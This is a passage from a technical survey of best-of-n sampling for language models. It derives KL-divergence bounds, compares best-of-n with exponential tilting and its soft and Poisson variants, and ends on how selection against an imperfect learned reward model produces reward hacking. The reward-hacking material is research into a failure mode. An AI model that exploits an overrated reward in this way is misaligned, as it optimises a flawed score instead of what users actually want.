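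KL ≈ ½ · log(½ · e^100) + ½ · log(½) = 50 − 0.69 ≈ 49.3 nats.

This suggests about 2.6 × 10²¹ draws, but that many draws barely reduce the error. A single draw, returned without selection, already has a total variation error of about 0.5, because it reproduces the ordinary half of the target. After 2.6 × 10²¹ draws, the smallest possible error is E_n ≈ 0.5 − n · e^−100, which is still 0.5 to more than twenty decimal places. Removing the remaining error takes on the order of e^100 draws, or about 10⁴³. The selection limit gives a minimum of ½ · e^100, and the figure with independent draws is 0.69 · e^100.

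The log density ratio has two clusters here, one near −0.7 and one near 99.3. The KL divergence is their average, and the target has no responses with a log ratio near that value. Compared with a hard constraint to A, mixing in the base model halves the KL divergence, from 100 nats to about 50, but the number of draws needed to include A in the right proportion stays on the order of e^100. The coverage tail describes this correctly, since it stays at one half for every M from just above ½ up to ½ · e^100.

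Importance sampling would not reveal the problem. In practically every run, all the draws would have weight ½, so the estimate for the constant function 1 would be ½ instead of 1, with no observed variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against judging convergence by the observed variance of the weights.

Milder mixtures occur in trained models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small transformer to find paths through graphs, using a 90/10 mix of two kinds of problem. The two kinds required opposite choices at every fork, and the model could not learn to tell them apart. Here the base model is the transformer and the target is the distribution of correct training answers. KL divergence fell throughout training, while the coverage tail improved at first and then worsened, as the model fit the common kind of problem more closely and the rarer kind less well. The two measures predicted pass@n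 about equally well for small n, but the coverage tail predicted it better for large n. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was therefore not the best one to sample from repeatedly.

### What the limit assumes

The selection limit holds for any reward and any selection rule, but it depends on how the system generates the candidates and what it returns.

A method that chooses among n samples must return one of those samples. Majority voting counts if it returns a response from the winning group. A system that merges several drafts into a new response does not count, since the base model might almost never have written the result in one attempt.

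The proof requires each draw, taken by itself, to follow the base model, but it doesn't require the draws to be independent. Coordinating the draws so that they spread out evenly can avoid the extra draws caused by chance duplicates (99 draws instead of 459 in the pass/fail example), but it cannot exceed the limit set by n. A system can exceed that limit relative to the base model by changing the distribution it draws from, for example by rewriting the prompt, sampling from a further-trained model or asking for a revision of an earlier attempt. The limit then applies relative to the new distribution, which may be much closer to the target.

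Finally, the limit applies to the whole response only if the system chooses among complete responses. If it chooses among n candidates at each of H tokens, the limit applies to each step separately, and the density ratio of the whole response can reach n^H. For the 1,000 choices at 57/43, the largest ratio at any one token is 1.14. Exact rejection sampling token by token therefore takes 1.14 draws per token on average, or about 1,140 token draws in total, whereas exact rejection sampling of complete responses takes an average of 8 × 10⁵⁶ responses. Sampling token by token requires the target's next-token probabilities. These are simple in the example because the choices are independent, but in general they depend on how each partial response is likely to end.

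## The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

The output distribution of best-of-n depends on the rewards only through how they rank the base model's responses. If rewards have no ties and the n samples rarely include the same response twice, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is almost exactly log n − (n−1)/n. This is within one nat of log n, the upper bound for any rule that selects one of n samples.

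### Deriving the formula

Give each response a rank v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of base-model responses that score below it. If rewards vary continuously, the rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed, so a tenth of all draws have a rank above 0.9. Best-of-n returns the draw with the largest rank. That rank is below v only if all n ranks are, which has probability v^n. Differentiating gives the winner's rank a density of n · v^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. This is also the density ratio, so

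KL = E[log(n · v^(n−1))] = log n + (n−1) · E[log v],

where the average is over winners. For a winner, v^n is itself uniform between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of a uniform variable averages −1. Hence E[log v] = −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives an example in which the formula is exact. The response is a random number between 0 and 1, and larger numbers earn higher rewards.

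| n | Limit for any selection rule, log n (nats) | Best-of-n formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

The last two rows come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They fitted a curve relating reward to KL divergence on data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, using sixty times as many samples to reach a KL divergence about four nats higher.

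Solving the formula for n gives about e^(D+1) draws to reach a divergence of D nats, or roughly 400 draws for 5 nats, 60,000 for 10 and 1.3 billion for 20. This is e (about 2.7) times the minimum set by the selection limit.

The derivation also shows that the log density ratio has a standard deviation of (n−1)/n across selected samples, which is below one nat for every n. KL divergence therefore reliably indicates the number of draws for best-of-n's own output distribution, unlike for the misleading targets in the previous section.

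### An upper bound, not an equality

For years, researchers treated the formula as exact. Gao and colleagues computed their KL values from it, following Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarization. The formula remains the usual horizontal axis for plots of reward against optimization. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls it the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate" and uses it for up to 8,192 draws, or 8.0 nats.

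Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is the model with two equally likely responses, in effect a fair coin. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 2^−n. The true divergence is

KL = log 2 − h(2^−n), where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x).

At n = 4 the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 10 the values are 0.69 and 1.40, and at n = 1,000 they are 0.69 and 5.91. The true value never exceeds log 2, because a response with base probability ½ can at most double in probability.

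The general proof uses the same ranking. When there are finitely many responses, each one occupies an interval of ranks as wide as its base probability. If the interval runs from a to b, a single draw lands in it with probability b − a, and the best of n lands in it with probability b^n − a^n. Within the interval, the largest of n uniform variables falls near the upper end more often than near the lower end. The formula counts this unevenness as divergence, but it doesn't affect the output because every point in the interval stands for the same response. The formula minus the true divergence is the sum of these extra amounts, none of which can be negative.

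Best-of-n therefore needs at least e^(D+1) draws to reach D nats, apart from a small correction at low n. It can need many more, and with the fair coin no number of draws reaches even one nat.

### When the formula is accurate

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ if no response has a base probability above δ. They derive this from a slightly tighter bound, which replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws are identical. The tighter bound equals four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws, so the formula is nearly exact whenever duplicates are very unlikely. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it is at most 0.002 nats too high.

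Some duplication has little effect on the formula's accuracy, however. For 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, the bound on the gap is about 2,000 nats, which is useless, but the actual gap is 0.04 nats. At n = 10,000, the actual gap is 1.3 nats. The gap depends mostly on whether the top response is likely to appear in the batch. If its base probability is ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε) once n is well above 1/ε. The formula keeps rising with log n, so the gap grows without limit.

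The divergence can rise in steps before it levels off. One of Beirami and colleagues' test models has five possible responses. The best has probability 10⁻⁴, and the other four share the rest equally. The true divergence is 1.4 nats at n = 100 and 1.8 at n = 1,000, while the formula gives 3.6 and 5.9. In this range, almost all batches contain the best of the four common responses and nothing better, so more draws barely change the output. The divergence then climbs to 9.2 nats by n = 100,000, as finding the rare response becomes nearly certain.

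Ties in the reward, like duplicate responses, can make the formula overestimate the divergence, and the bound in terms of δ does not account for them. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs pass a set of unit tests, and that the programs are so long that no two samples are ever identical, so δ is practically zero. All passing programs get the same reward, so selection can raise a passing program's probability at most a hundredfold. The divergence therefore stays below log 100, or 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 8.2 nats at n = 10,000.

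The formula also gives the same value for every prompt, although the true divergence varies between prompts. Beirami and colleagues tested four hand-picked prompts on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using either the response's log-likelihood or its brevity as the reward. With the log-likelihood reward, the formula was already well above the true divergence at about n = 20 for prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?"

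### Estimating the divergence from the returned response

To correct the formula without listing every response, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the base model's probability ε for the response that best-of-n returned:

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [log n + (n−1) · log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1 − (1−ε)^n) · log((1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε).

The calculation assumes that the returned response has the highest reward of any possible response, so it occupies the top ε of the ranking. Best-of-n then returns it with probability 1 − (1−ε)^n, and the second term is its contribution to the KL divergence. The first term covers all other responses as if their rewards were continuous. The estimate is close to log n − (n−1)/n when nε is small and to log(1/ε) when nε is large. For the fair coin, the estimate is 0.50 nats at n = 4, where the true value is 0.46, and both are 0.69 at n = 10.

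If ε is the probability of the best response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. In practice the best response may never be sampled, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned response instead and averages over repeated runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is still an upper bound. They have not proved it, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases support it. The estimate never exceeds the original formula, but it can vary a lot between runs when a rare top response appears in some batches and not in others.

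The tests on Gemma are weaker evidence than the toy examples because the true divergence for Gemma is unknown. They compare the estimator with the proven bound instead, using 100 samples to find the probability of the best response. The estimator also does not account for ties. In the unit-test example, every returned program has a tiny base probability, so the estimate stays near 8.2 nats although the true value is 4.6. Replacing ε with the pass rate would fix this.

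The KL divergence is simpler to estimate for a system that keeps drawing responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate. This estimate is 0 if the first success comes on the first draw and 5.2 if it comes on the hundredth.

### Win rate and the trade-off with divergence

The win rate is the chance that best-of-n's response scores higher than a single fresh draw from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most n/(n+1). The fresh draw and the n candidates all come from the same distribution, so without ties the fresh draw scores highest with probability 1/(n+1). The bound is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000.

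Duplicates affect the win rate less than they affect the KL divergence. The win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)δ/2, a bound that grows linearly in n rather than quadratically. For large n, the shortfall approaches half the probability of the top response, because the fresh draw is sometimes that same response. With the fair coin, the win rate approaches 75%.

Together, the two formulas show that returns diminish quickly. Best-of-10 wins 91% of comparisons at a divergence of 1.4 nats, best-of-100 wins 99% at 3.6 nats, and best-of-1,000 wins 99.9% at 5.9 nats. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws therefore raises the win rate by less than one percentage point. Beirami and colleagues conclude that n below 1,000 can achieve very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence. The win rate here uses the same reward that selected the response, so it does not measure whether people would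 prefer the result.

Published trade-off curves that use the formula are conservative because they overstate the divergence at a given win rate. For the fair coin at n = 100, such a curve shows a 75% win rate at 3.6 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69 nats. With continuous rewards, best-of-n reaches the same win rate at only 0.43 nats. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that no combination of base model and reward gives best-of-n a better trade-off than the continuous case.

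An alternative to best-of-n is to draw responses until one reaches a threshold. If a tenth of draws reach it, this method takes ten draws on average and wins 95% of comparisons, but its divergence is 2.3 nats. Lowering the threshold until the divergence matches best-of-10's 1.4 nats reduces the win rate to 88% and the average number of draws to four. The threshold method therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but less often at the same divergence. It may be the better choice for a system limited mainly by compute, provided the system can tolerate an unpredictable number of draws.

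A third option, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n samples at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the best. For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its divergence is at most

log( n / (1 + (n−1) · exp(−R/β)) ).

This bound never exceeds R/β, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the KL divergence from the base model is at most 2 nats for any number of draws. As β goes to zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n and the bound becomes log n, which is up to one nat looser than the bound from the ranking argument.

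### Other divergences, and the reverse direction

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof, which extends to many other measures of distance. The proof expresses the reward of a single draw as an increasing function of an exponential random variable. The reward of the best of n draws is then the same function of the largest of n such variables. Applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the divergence between them (the data processing inequality). The divergence between a single exponential variable and the largest of n is easy to compute, and it gives an upper bound on the divergence between the language model distributions.

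This proof allows ties in reward, as long as best-of-n chooses among tied responses in proportion to their probabilities under the base model. It also shows that the bound is exact when no two responses have the same reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution. Mroueh's bounds are as follows, with values for three batch sizes.

| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
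|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL of best-of-n from the base model | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 | 5.91 |
| KL of the base model from best-of-n | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 58.8 | 992 |
| Chi-squared (C_avg − 1) | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 31.3 | 499 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Squared Hellinger (maximum 2) | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | log(n^α/(α(n−1)+1))/(α−1) | 0.83 (α = 2) | 3.47 (α = 2) | 6.22 (α = 2) |

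The chi-squared row implies that the average coverage of best-of-n is at most n²/(2n−1). For large n, this bound is about n/2, so its logarithm is 0.69 nats below log n, while the KL divergence is one nat below log n.

The first two rows compare the same two distributions in opposite directions, yet at n = 1,000 one divergence is nearly 170 times the other. Mroueh calls the base model's divergence from best-of-n the forward KL, which makes the usual direction the reverse KL. The reverse KL averages over best-of-n's outputs, and the selection limit keeps it from growing faster than log n.

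The forward KL instead averages over ordinary base-model responses, including poor ones that best-of-n almost never returns. With n = 64, best-of-n returns a median-quality response only if none of the other 63 draws beats it. This makes the response about 10¹⁷ times less likely than under the base model, which contributes a term of 39 nats to the average. Each further draw roughly halves the probability, so the forward KL grows in proportion to n.

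The fair coin shows the same contrast, even though its reverse KL is bounded. At n = 100, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 34 nats. The forward KL is large because best-of-100 very rarely returns the worse response, not because the better one is hard to find.

### Choosing block by block

These results all concern selection among complete responses. Block-wise best-of-n samples n continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there until the response ends. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) introduced the method, using a learned value function to score the partial responses.

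By the chain rule, the divergences of the blocks add up. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total is at most the expected number of blocks times [log n − (n−1)/n]. With n = 4 and eight blocks, this bound is 5.1 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 440 complete responses to reach that divergence. Block-wise selection generates only about four responses' worth of tokens, because it samples four candidates for each block and continues the response from only the one it selects.

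The theorem bounds the divergence but does not guarantee any gain in reward, because it holds for any scorer, including one that moves the output away from the base model without improving it. The method's savings in practice therefore have to be measured.

Mudgal and colleagues tested block-wise selection with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the reward was response length, it matched best-of-50 in both length and divergence with n = 6, an eightfold reduction in n. They report reductions of up to tenfold. The divergences in this comparison were upper bounds from the formulas, not measurements. With n = 6, reaching the best-of-50 bound of 2.9 nats takes about three blocks per response.

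The results were weaker for rewards that are harder to predict. On helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarization, block-wise selection clearly improved on the base model but did not match ordinary best-of-n. A likely reason is that the value functions were less accurate than the reward model. On held-out pairs of complete responses from the helpfulness and harmlessness data, they picked the preferred response 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Even when the reward was length, only one of two ways of training the value function worked well with blocks, and the other gave much noisier predictions.

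Shorter blocks allow more selections but generally gave a lower win rate for the same bound on divergence. Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the saving over ordinary best-of-n would disappear. Block-wise selection also reduces waiting time, because the system can show the first block immediately after choosing it, while ordinary best-of-n has to finish all n responses first.

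## When best-of-n matches exponential tilting

The KL divergence of best-of-n measures how far selection moves the output distribution from the base model, but not how much it raises the expected reward. The tilted distribution has the highest expected reward possible at a given divergence, so it is the natural benchmark. Best-of-n can come very close to that reward or fall well short of it, depending on how rewards are distributed under the base model.

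### The highest reward at a given divergence

The penalized objective J(π) equals β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*), as shown at the start. Subtracting J(π) from J(π\*) and rearranging gives

E_{π\*}[r] − E_π[r] = β · (KL(π\*‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)) + β · KL(π‖π\*).

If π is no further from the base model than π\* is, both terms on the right are nonnegative, so π cannot have a higher expected reward than π\*. Varying β gives the highest expected reward at each divergence, a curve called the reward–KL frontier.

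The equation also shows how far a method is from this frontier. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses it in this form: if π's KL divergence from the base model is no greater than π\*'s, and its expected reward is at most ε lower, then KL(π‖π\*) is at most ε/β. A method that nearly matches the tilt's reward within the same KL limit must therefore nearly match its whole distribution. If π and π\* have the same expected reward, KL(π‖π\*) equals π's divergence from the base model minus π\*'s.

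### Long responses with independent tokens

Yang and colleagues compare the two methods in a simplified model. A response consists of m tokens drawn independently from the same distribution p, and its reward is the sum of its tokens' fixed rewards. Under the tilted distribution, the tokens are still independent, and each is drawn from φ, a tilted version of p. If φ has a KL divergence of δ nats from p, the whole response has a divergence of mδ nats. Yang and colleagues set the number of draws to N = exp(mδ), so that best-of-N also stays within mδ nats of the base model.

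Their theorem states that KL(π_N‖π\*)/m goes to zero as m grows, where π_N is the output distribution of best-of-N. The reasoning comes from large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of unusual averages shrink. In this model, the reward depends only on the response's token mix, meaning the share of each token in it. By Sanov's theorem, the chance that one draw has a mix close to t is about exp(−m · KL(t‖p)). Among exp(mδ) draws, the expected number with a mix close to t is therefore about

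exp(m · (δ − KL(t‖p))).

For large m, this number is very large if t is within δ nats of p and practically zero if it is further away. The batch therefore contains every mix within δ nats and almost nothing beyond, and best-of-N returns the one with the highest reward. φ is the mix with the highest reward within δ nats of p, so the winning mix converges to φ. The reward per token then converges to the tilt's, and the ε/β bound turns this into a statement about KL divergence.

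### The three-token example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a vocabulary of three tokens, which have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% under the base model. The first token has the highest reward and the second has the lowest. With δ = 0.11 and m = 10, the budget is 1.1 nats and N is about 3. The tilt changes the probabilities to about 39%, 16% and 45%.

They describe the average mix of best-of-3 as "remarkably close" to this, but it is about 30%, 21% and 49%, with a little over half of the tilt's gain in reward. Best-of-3 diverges from the base model by at most 0.43 nats, compared with 1.1 for the tilt, because the divergence of best-of-N is almost one nat below log N when N is large and 0.67 nats below it here. A tilt of 0.43 nats gives 31%, 21% and 48%, which is close to best-of-3. A gap of up to one nat matters a great deal when the tilt's divergence is 1.1 nats but hardly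 at all when it is 100, which is why a result about long responses can leave it out.

Even when the mixes agree, best-of-n and exponential tilting differ in detail. In another of the paper's examples, best-of-2 chooses between two-token responses, with the same token probabilities and rewards. Each position in the chosen response holds the best token 33% of the time. If the positions were independent, both would hold it 11% of the time, but they do so only 8% of the time. One good token is often enough to win, so selection favors a good token in the other position less strongly.

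### What the limit leaves open

The theorem concerns the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilt, so the total divergence may still grow with length. It also does not reduce the number of draws needed. At 0.11 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL budget of 110 nats, and best-of-N needs about 6 × 10⁴⁷ draws to match the tilt.

Normally distributed rewards are a natural test case for the size and cause of the remaining gap, since a sum of many independent token rewards is roughly normal. If the reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base model, a tilt that raises the mean to λ has a KL divergence of λ²/2 nats. Mroueh proves that no method can raise the mean reward by more than √(2 · KL) standard deviations when the reward's tails are no heavier than normal. The tilt reaches this limit exactly when rewards are normal.

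Tilting therefore requires a KL divergence of 4.5 nats to raise the mean by 3 standard deviations. The highest of n standard normal draws averages 3 when n is about 443, so best-of-n requires a divergence of log 443 − 442/443, or 5.1 nats, for the same increase. The table compares the two methods for other values of n.

| n | Mean reward (standard deviations) | KL of best-of-n (nats) | KL of the tilt with the same mean (nats) | Difference |
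|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 | 0.28 |
| 443 | 3.00 | 5.10 | 4.50 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.21 | 7.42 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 12.82 | 11.83 | 0.99 |

The mean rewards are equal in each row, so the last column is also the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt. This divergence keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the gain in reward. This suggests that in the independent-token model, where the gain grows as √m standard deviations, the total divergence grows as half the logarithm of m. This is consistent with the theorem because (log m)/m goes to zero.

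The gap arises because the two methods produce different spreads of reward. The tilt keeps the base model's standard deviation of 1, so 16% of its responses score below 2 and 16% score above 4. Best-of-443 scores below 2 about once in 27,000 responses and above 4 only 1.4% of the time. Making mediocre responses this rare uses divergence that the tilt instead uses to make very good responses more common.

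The tilt's lower KL divergence does not mean it takes fewer draws to sample from. Best-of-n always returns the highest-reward draw, so no other rule can get a higher expected reward from 443 draws. By the selection limit, sampling from the tilt with a total variation error of 10% takes at least 1,850 draws. Best-of-n also needs more than exp(KL) draws to reach the same mean, since exp(4.5) is about 90 and the best of 90 draws averages only 2.47.

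Mroueh also gives an explicit bound on the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt at finite n, for rewards between −M and M and n = exp(D), where D is the tilt's divergence from the base model:

KL(π_n‖π\*) ≤ √(2π) · (M/β) · (exp(2M/β) − 1) · exp(−D/2).

The last factor shrinks as D grows, but the other factors grow faster than it shrinks. With rewards in this range, a tilted distribution can diverge from the base model by at most 2M/β nats, so a divergence of D nats requires M/β to be at least D/2. The bound is therefore at least 53 nats at D = 4.5 and increases for larger D, which is too large to show that the two distributions are close.

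### Tokens with memory

Real tokens depend on the ones before them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov chains, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The reward is now a sum over adjacent positions, so it can, for example, penalize repetition. With n = exp(mδ), the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt, divided by m, again goes to zero. The proof follows the same plan but counts transitions between states instead of single tokens.

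The tilt multiplies the probability of each transition by exp(reward/β) and by the expected weight of the rest of the response, then renormalizes. Its transition probabilities therefore depend on how much of the response remains, but they approach fixed values far from the end.

This removes the least realistic assumption, but the result still requires responses that are long compared with the time the chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. A modern language model conditions on everything it has written so far, so a response of ordinary length may not be long enough. Many rewards also cannot be split into local pieces. For instance, whether a proof is correct can depend on two steps that are pages apart.

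### Rewards for which the two coincide exactly

For some reward distributions, best-of-n is a tilted distribution at every n, with no need for long responses. Without ties, the density ratio of best-of-n is n · v^(n−1), where v is the response's rank between 0 and 1. This can be written as

n · exp((n−1) · log v).

Best-of-n therefore always tilts the base model, but by log v instead of the actual reward r. It matches the tilt by r exactly when r/β equals (n−1) · log v plus a constant. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that this happens if and only if the rewards have a maximum b and the shortfall b − r follows an exponential distribution with mean β(n−1). The base model's rewards are then concentrated just below the maximum, with a long tail of lower rewards.

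With a single reward distribution of this kind, best-of-n exactly matches an exponential tilt for every n. If the mean shortfall is 1, best-of-11 matches the tilt with β = 0.1, and best-of-101 matches the tilt with β = 0.01.

Best-of-n can match exponential tilting exactly only when rewards are continuous, but the two are nearly equal in a discrete version. For d equally likely responses with rewards of the same shape, the divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions is about n/(8(n−2)d²). With n = 10 and d = 100, that is 0.000016 nats.

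This result may explain why Yang and colleagues found best-of-n so close to the tilt in their experiment. They generated random base distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible responses, and the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Their reward is the logarithm of a second random distribution, q. If they generated q by normalizing uniform random numbers, which is a simple way to do it, their rewards had almost exactly the shape for which best-of-n and the tilt coincide, because minus the logarithm of a uniform number is exponentially distributed. In that case, their result would be little evidence of how closely the two match for other rewards.

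Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so the size of the reward differences doesn't affect its choice. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible responses, whose base probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has a KL divergence of 0.60 nats and an average reward of 0.28, while the tilt reaches 0.37 at the same divergence. Best-of-5 returns the middle response, which is barely better than the worst, more than half the time and the best response 23% of the time. The tilt returns the middle response 18% of the time and the best 41% of the time. Best-of-n doesn't come close to the frontier until n is around 50, when nearly every batch contains the best response.

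### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n does take the size of the rewards into account, because it picks among the n draws in proportion to exp(r/β). Li and colleagues used this rule with a small learned scorer and proved that its output converges to the tilted distribution as the number of draws goes to infinity. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a bound for finite n, which in terms of average coverage reads

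KL(π\*‖π_soft) ≤ log(1 + (C_avg − 1)/n).

The proof starts from the probability that a response y is selected from the batch, which is exp(r(y)/β) divided by the batch's total weight. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this fraction is at least its value when each of the other n − 1 weights is replaced by its mean, Z. The output probability of y is therefore at least π\*(y) / (1 + (w(y) − 1)/n), where w is the density ratio. Taking logarithms, averaging over the target, and applying Jensen's inequality again gives the bound.

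About 10 × C_avg draws are thus enough to bring the divergence down to 0.1 nats, but this can still be a large number. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's general bound guarantees 0.1 nats with 366 draws at β = 0.2 and with 55,000 at β = 0.1. For normal rewards and a gain of 3 standard deviations, C_avg is e⁹, or about 8,100, and the same guarantee takes 77,000 draws, while best-of-n reaches the same mean reward with 443. Soft best-of-n is therefore useful when the proportions of the target matter, not as a way to get high rewards with fewer draws.

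The paper also argues that the 1/n rate cannot be improved, but the true divergence can fall much faster. In the two-response model with weights 1 and 9, the divergence falls from 0.0017 nats at n = 10 to about 0.00001 at n = 100, while the bound falls only from 0.062 to 0.0064.

Long responses still need as many draws as before. With independent tokens and additive rewards, C_avg is a product over the tokens, so the number of draws grows exponentially with length. The paper derives similar growth for ordinary best-of-n. Suppose half of the base model's tokens are good and we want a 1,000-token response in which three quarters are good. A single response drawn from the base model meets this goal with probability at most e^−125. Drawing two candidates at each position and keeping the better one makes three quarters of the tokens good on average and takes 2,000 token draws, but the system must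 score every token.

### Win rate and Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-n does much better when the goal is the win rate against the base model. A response with rank v wins with probability v, so the win rate is the average rank. By the argument for the frontier, the distribution with the highest win rate at a given divergence is the base model tilted by v, with density ratio proportional to exp(cv) for some c. Best-of-n tilts the base model by log v instead, which has nearly the same effect because log v is close to v − 1 for the high ranks it usually returns.

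Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal in the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. The optimal distribution needs 1.398 nats to match the win rate of best-of-10, which uses 1.403. With continuous rewards, the difference is largest at n = 3, at 0.023 nats, and shrinks roughly as 1/(2n²) for larger n. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-n close to the win-rate optimum when they plotted both for small discrete models.

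Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a variant called Best-of-Poisson, partly as a way to control reward hacking. It draws a random number K from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples K + 1 responses and returns the best. The average number of draws is μ + 1. All K + 1 ranks are below x with probability x · exp(−μ(1−x)), which gives the returned rank a density of

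(1 + μx) · exp(−μ(1−x)).

The exponential factor is the same as the one in the optimal tilt by rank. Assuming that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilt with the same expected reward.

Under this assumption the reward is the rank, so the comparison is the same as for win rate, where ordinary best-of-n is at most 0.023 nats above the optimum. Randomizing n can therefore reduce the KL divergence by at most about 0.02 nats. A more practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value. Best-of-n jumps from 0 nats at n = 1 to 0.19 at n = 2, while Best-of-Poisson can be set to anything in between.

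Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because a system can convert any reward to its rank. But this conversion changes the target from a tilt by the reward to a tilt by the rank. For normally distributed rewards and a gain of 3 standard deviations, Best-of-Poisson behaves almost exactly like best-of-n, and its KL divergence is about 0.6 nats higher than that of the tilt by the original reward.

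When the reward model makes mistakes, what can be proved about the number of draws also depends on whether the goal is win rate or expected reward. Sriraman and Block show that no algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate framework improves on best-of-n's guarantee for win rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Other algorithms have better guarantees for expected reward.

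## How many samples help when the reward model is imperfect

If the reward is correct, drawing more responses never makes best-of-n worse, because a new response replaces the current best only if it is better. With a learned reward model, drawing more responses can make the result worse, because it raises the chance of finding one that the reward model badly overrates, which best-of-n then returns. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. There is therefore a best value of n, which depends on how accurate the reward model is and how far the desired behavior is from the base model.

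### Two rewards and a measure of regret

Huang and colleagues consider a single prompt and two rewards. The true reward r\*(y), between 0 and R_max, is what the user cares about, such as whether a proof is valid, and the algorithm never observes it. The algorithm sees only a learned reward r̂(y), whose mean squared error on base-model responses is

ε² = E_{π_ref}[(r̂(y) − r\*(y))²].

Reward models are usually trained on the base model's responses, so it is natural to average their error over those responses. But this average barely limits the error on rare responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the learned reward can be off by 1 on a response that the base model writes one time in 10,000.

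An algorithm's regret is the expected true reward of a comparison distribution π_c minus that of the algorithm's output. π_c can be any distribution, such as the base model conditional on a correct answer. In this section, C_avg and C_∞ are the average and worst-case coverage of π_c.

### A limit that no amount of sampling removes

A reward model that is accurate on the base model's responses can be much less accurate on the responses of another distribution π. If w is the density ratio of π to the base model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

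E_π|r̂ − r\*| = E_{π_ref}[w · |r̂ − r\*|] ≤ √(E_{π_ref}[w²] · ε²) = √(C_avg(π) · ε²).

The average error under π can therefore be up to √C_avg(π) times ε. It reaches this maximum when the errors are proportional to the density ratio.

Huang and colleagues prove that a loss of this size is unavoidable. For any algorithm and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there exist a true reward, a learned reward with error at most ε, and a comparison distribution π_c with C_avg ≤ C for which the regret is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). In the proof, they set the learned reward to 0 for every response, so it contains no information. They then choose a true reward that is slightly higher on responses that π_c gives more probability than the algorithm does, and slightly lower on responses that π_c gives less. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 at C = 16 and 0.1 at C = 1,600. It does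 not depend on n, so it holds even with unlimited draws.

### One overrated response

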